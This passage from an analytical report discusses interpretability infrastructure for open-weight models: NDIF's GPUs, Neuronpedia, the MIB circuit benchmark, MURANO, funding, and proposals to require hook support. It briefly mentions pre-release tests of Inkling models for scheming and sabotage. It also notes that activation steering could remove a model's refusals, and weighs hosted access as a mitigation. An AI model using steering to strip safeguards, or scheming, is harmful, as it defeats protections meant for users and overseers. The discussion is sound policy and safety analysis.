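NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* describes a service with 32 GPUs, eight H200s in one machine and four A40s in each of six others. The H200s have 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,128 in total. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and DeepSeek R1 takes up at least 671 at eight bits per weight, so the H200 machine can't hold both at once. The page labels the 8- and 70-billion-weight Llama models "hot" and the two larger ones "warm", which presumably means on standby. The first person to use either of those may therefore have to wait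 for it to load. A model with a trillion weights would barely fit on the H200 machine even at eight bits per weight.

A shared service can also make popular models more popular. Llama 3.1, from 2024, appears in NNsight's sample code and is ready to use immediately, so a student who follows the tutorial will study Llama. The DeepSeek models that NDIF announced in February 2025 were the Llama-based versions with 8 and 70 billion weights, not R1 itself.

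On-demand loading should weaken this effect. In September 2025, NDIF said that users would eventually be able to load any model from Hugging Face and invited researchers to apply for a pilot. Someone still has to request a model, and NDIF's software has to support it. Large models also have to share eight H200s, so NDIF has to decide which requests come first.

Anyone can install NNsight, but NDIF's publicly funded computers are for educational and research users with an American affiliation or collaborator. The code is free, so others can set up their own service, but they have to supply the GPUs.

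A government could choose models by risk instead. CDO Magazine's *NIST Seeks Industry Partners to Host Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) reports that NIST was looking for companies to run open-weight models for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates threats to national security. Such a service could cover models that few academics use. But to support audits of the models' internals, the contracts would have to require hooks into their activations as well as text output.

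### Features, benchmarks and pipelines

NDIF provides computing power, but researchers also need trained tools, reliable methods and code that other people can rerun.

Neuronpedia, which Johnny Lin launched in 2023, lets users see what a sparse autoencoder (SAE) contains without downloading and running it. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, August 2026) compares interpretability software and lists activation recording, steering, SAE analysis and probing among Neuronpedia's features. It reports no support in Neuronpedia for activation patching or for analysing attention patterns.

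Neuronpedia's hosting also lets individuals share SAEs for models that have no official suite, as several have done for GPT-OSS and Olmo 3. This is probably the site's main benefit for neglected models. But it can show features only for models that somebody has already trained an SAE on, so models that researchers have overlooked are missing from its collection too.

An auditor with an unfamiliar model also has to choose an interpretability method. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that compares methods on the same models and tasks. One track tests how well a method finds circuits, and the other tests how well it finds where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

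To score a circuit, the benchmark replaces the activations outside it with activations from a different prompt. If m measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer, the score is

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

If m is 3 for the full model, −1 with everything replaced, and 2 with only the circuit intact, then f is 3/4, meaning the circuit recovers three quarters of the behaviour. The benchmark calculates f for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, so researchers can't make a method win by picking a convenient size.

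A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that work against the correct answer. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two totals. One rewards high scores, which suits a researcher looking for the components that help the model answer correctly. The other rewards scores close to 1, which suits a researcher who wants to explain everything the model does. An auditor would often need the second, because a component that suppresses a behaviour may matter as much as one that produces it.

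Methods that estimate each component's effect, or that learn which components to keep, did best at finding circuits. The best method for finding variables was supervised, meaning it learns from labelled examples. SAE features did no better than the model's raw activations. For finding variables, then, lacking an SAE suite may be a smaller handicap than lacking good examples.

MIB's choice of models shows how hard it is to move beyond the ones researchers already favour. Mueller and colleagues chose Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small, partly because they are prominent in the field. GPT-2 Small got 92% of the Mary-and-John sentences right but only 6% of the simple multiple-choice questions and 3% of the school science questions, so researchers can't use it to study how models answer those questions. However, they chose two of the four tasks because researchers had hardly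 studied them, and Qwen-2.5 had also received little attention.

MURANO addresses the work of combining several libraries. A researcher lists the steps of an experiment, such as loading a model, recording activations, changing them and measuring the result. Each step declares its inputs and outputs, so the software can catch a missing input. All steps use the same naming scheme for components, in which `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` means the query of attention head 3 in layer 5 at the last token.

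Bayat Makou and colleagues used MURANO to repeat parts of two earlier studies. On GPT-2 Small, they recovered the three heads that most strongly promote the correct name in the Mary-and-John task. An earlier finding about how other heads influence these three held for only two. Replacing the outputs of all three heads with averages hardly changed the model's preference for the correct name (3.48 before, 3.52 after), so the heads may not be necessary for the answer.

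A rerun of an experiment that steers LLaMA-2-13B towards judging statements true or false reproduced the main effects to within 0.03 of the original figures, but the accuracy of some probes differed by up to 10.5 percentage points. An auditor who wanted to use one of those probes would need to know about the difference, and might never find it without a rerun.

The code for the GPT-2 experiment took 17 statements with MURANO, compared with 35 in NNsight alone. This doesn't prove that MURANO saves time, because nobody measured how long the code took to write. MURANO can't yet handle agents that use tools and remember earlier steps, though many audits now examine such agents. Its demonstrations use GPT-2, Llama 2 and Gemma 2, all from 2024 or earlier.

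### Help from developers

Developers can supply things that outsiders can't build for themselves. Ai2 says that its open releases have helped independent researchers find unintended behaviours, gaps in medical knowledge, the origins of a model's reasoning, and passages reused from human writing. Researchers can also take an Olmicro checkpoint from the middle of training and continue training it with a different recipe. They can use this to test what caused a behaviour, whereas with only the final weights they can just examine the result.

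The company Thinking Machines Lab is more concerned about what happens when weights become public. Its proposal, *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), calls for releasing models in stages, such as monitored access through an interface, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders. At each stage, the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

Before releasing its Inkling models, the company gave four organisations early access. Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned the models to see how dangerous they could become. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add much risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

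Early access lets outsiders find problems while the developer can still act on them. But only organisations the developer invites get it, and a developer with something to hide can choose not to offer it.

### Who pays for the tools?

NDIF depends mainly on one grant. The US National Science Foundation announced $9 million for Northeastern University, which leads the project. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a public record of the grant, shows that the agency had committed $6.2 million by August 2025 and that the funding period ends in April 2028. The GPUs NDIF uses belong to a university computing centre in Illinois.

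Nine million dollars over four years is about $2.3 million a year, while Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $200 million a year on embedded evaluation and related work. The purposes differ, but the contrast suggests how little money supports tools that any researcher can use.

Few people maintain these tools. NDIF's team page lists five professors, three software engineers and an outreach manager. NDIF lists no open jobs on its *Get Involved* page but welcomes unpaid contributors. TransformerLens has relied largely on one maintainer at a time.

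The tools also depend on one another. MURANO accesses models through nnterp, so it relies on NNsight and Hugging Face's `transformers` library too. A change to `transformers` can break all the tools built on it, as release 4.54 nearly did. Shared tools save many teams from each solving the same problem, but a bug in one can affect every team that uses it.

With so little time, maintainers sensibly work on what users request. This leaves out models that few researchers ask for, even if many people use products built on them. AI coding agents could make these models easier to support. NNsight now comes with instructions for such agents, and TransformerLens has used agents to draft adapters. But someone still has to check the results on the real model, which requires hardware that can run it.

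### Should developers have to supply hook support?

Governments or funders could require developers to ship hook support with each open-weight release, or pay them to do it. The minimum might be model code that outsiders can interrupt, an adapter for a common hook library, and a test showing that the hooks leave the model's output unchanged.

Developers are in a good position to do this work because they know the architecture and already have the hardware to run the full model. The maintainers of TransformerLens could test only tiny versions of Llama 4 and MiniMax-M2, whereas Meta and MiniMax could test the full models.

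Cost is a stronger objection to requiring trained tools than to requiring hooks. Writing and testing an adapter is a small job for a company that can train a large model. A full suite of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can cost far more, so a rule requiring one could discourage small developers from releasing weights at all. It would also commit them to a method whose value researchers still dispute.

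A rule that named a specific library could also lock in a design that the library's developers might soon want to replace, as NNsight's developers did with the intervention graph. It would be safer to require documented access points and a working test, and let each library build on them.

A rule would also be hard to enforce, because many of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies that American or European law might not reach. Payment avoids this problem, since a funder can pay anyone to write an adapter for a public model, whether or not the developer cooperates.

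Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that people could use intervention tools to weaken a model's safeguards, for example by steering it away from refusing. When a model's weights are public, ready-made hooks add little to this danger, because an attacker can already fine-tune the model or write their own hooks in a few lines of PyTorch. A free hosting service adds more, because it gives computing power to people who couldn't run the model themselves. But the service's operator can require accounts, watch for abuse and ban users, whereas nobody can recall weights after release.

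For this reason, hosted hooks could be a useful middle step between a text-only interface and a full release. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* presents NNsight as a way to examine and customise a large model "without taking custody of the weights". Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say closed developers could adopt their system too, and encourage them to do so.

NDIF's current safeguards would not be enough for a closed model. They stop one user from changing the model for others, but they don't need to keep the weights secret because the weights are already public. The developer of a closed model would also have to restrict which activations leave the server, perhaps with a secure enclave, and would still decide who gets access.

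### Has this changed which models researchers study?

The available usage figures don't show whether shared infrastructure brings more systems under scrutiny, because none of them separates papers by model. NDIF reports use by more than 100 universities and laboratories, over 1,000 citations and more than 110 published papers. The paper count covers both NDIF and the NNsight library, so it includes papers by researchers who ran NNsight on their own computers, possibly with GPT-2.

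The five sampled papers from 2025 and 2026 show no sign of a shift, even though NDIF was already hosting larger models than any used in them. But five papers are too few to settle the question. Some of the teams may not have qualified for access, and others may have had good scientific reasons to use small models.

NDIF could supply much better evidence. Researchers specify a model for every remote experiment, so the service could publish the number of experiments and research groups for each model, along with the requests it turned down. These figures would show whether researchers still prefer small, familiar models when larger ones are free to run. Many refused requests would suggest a shortage of GPUs.
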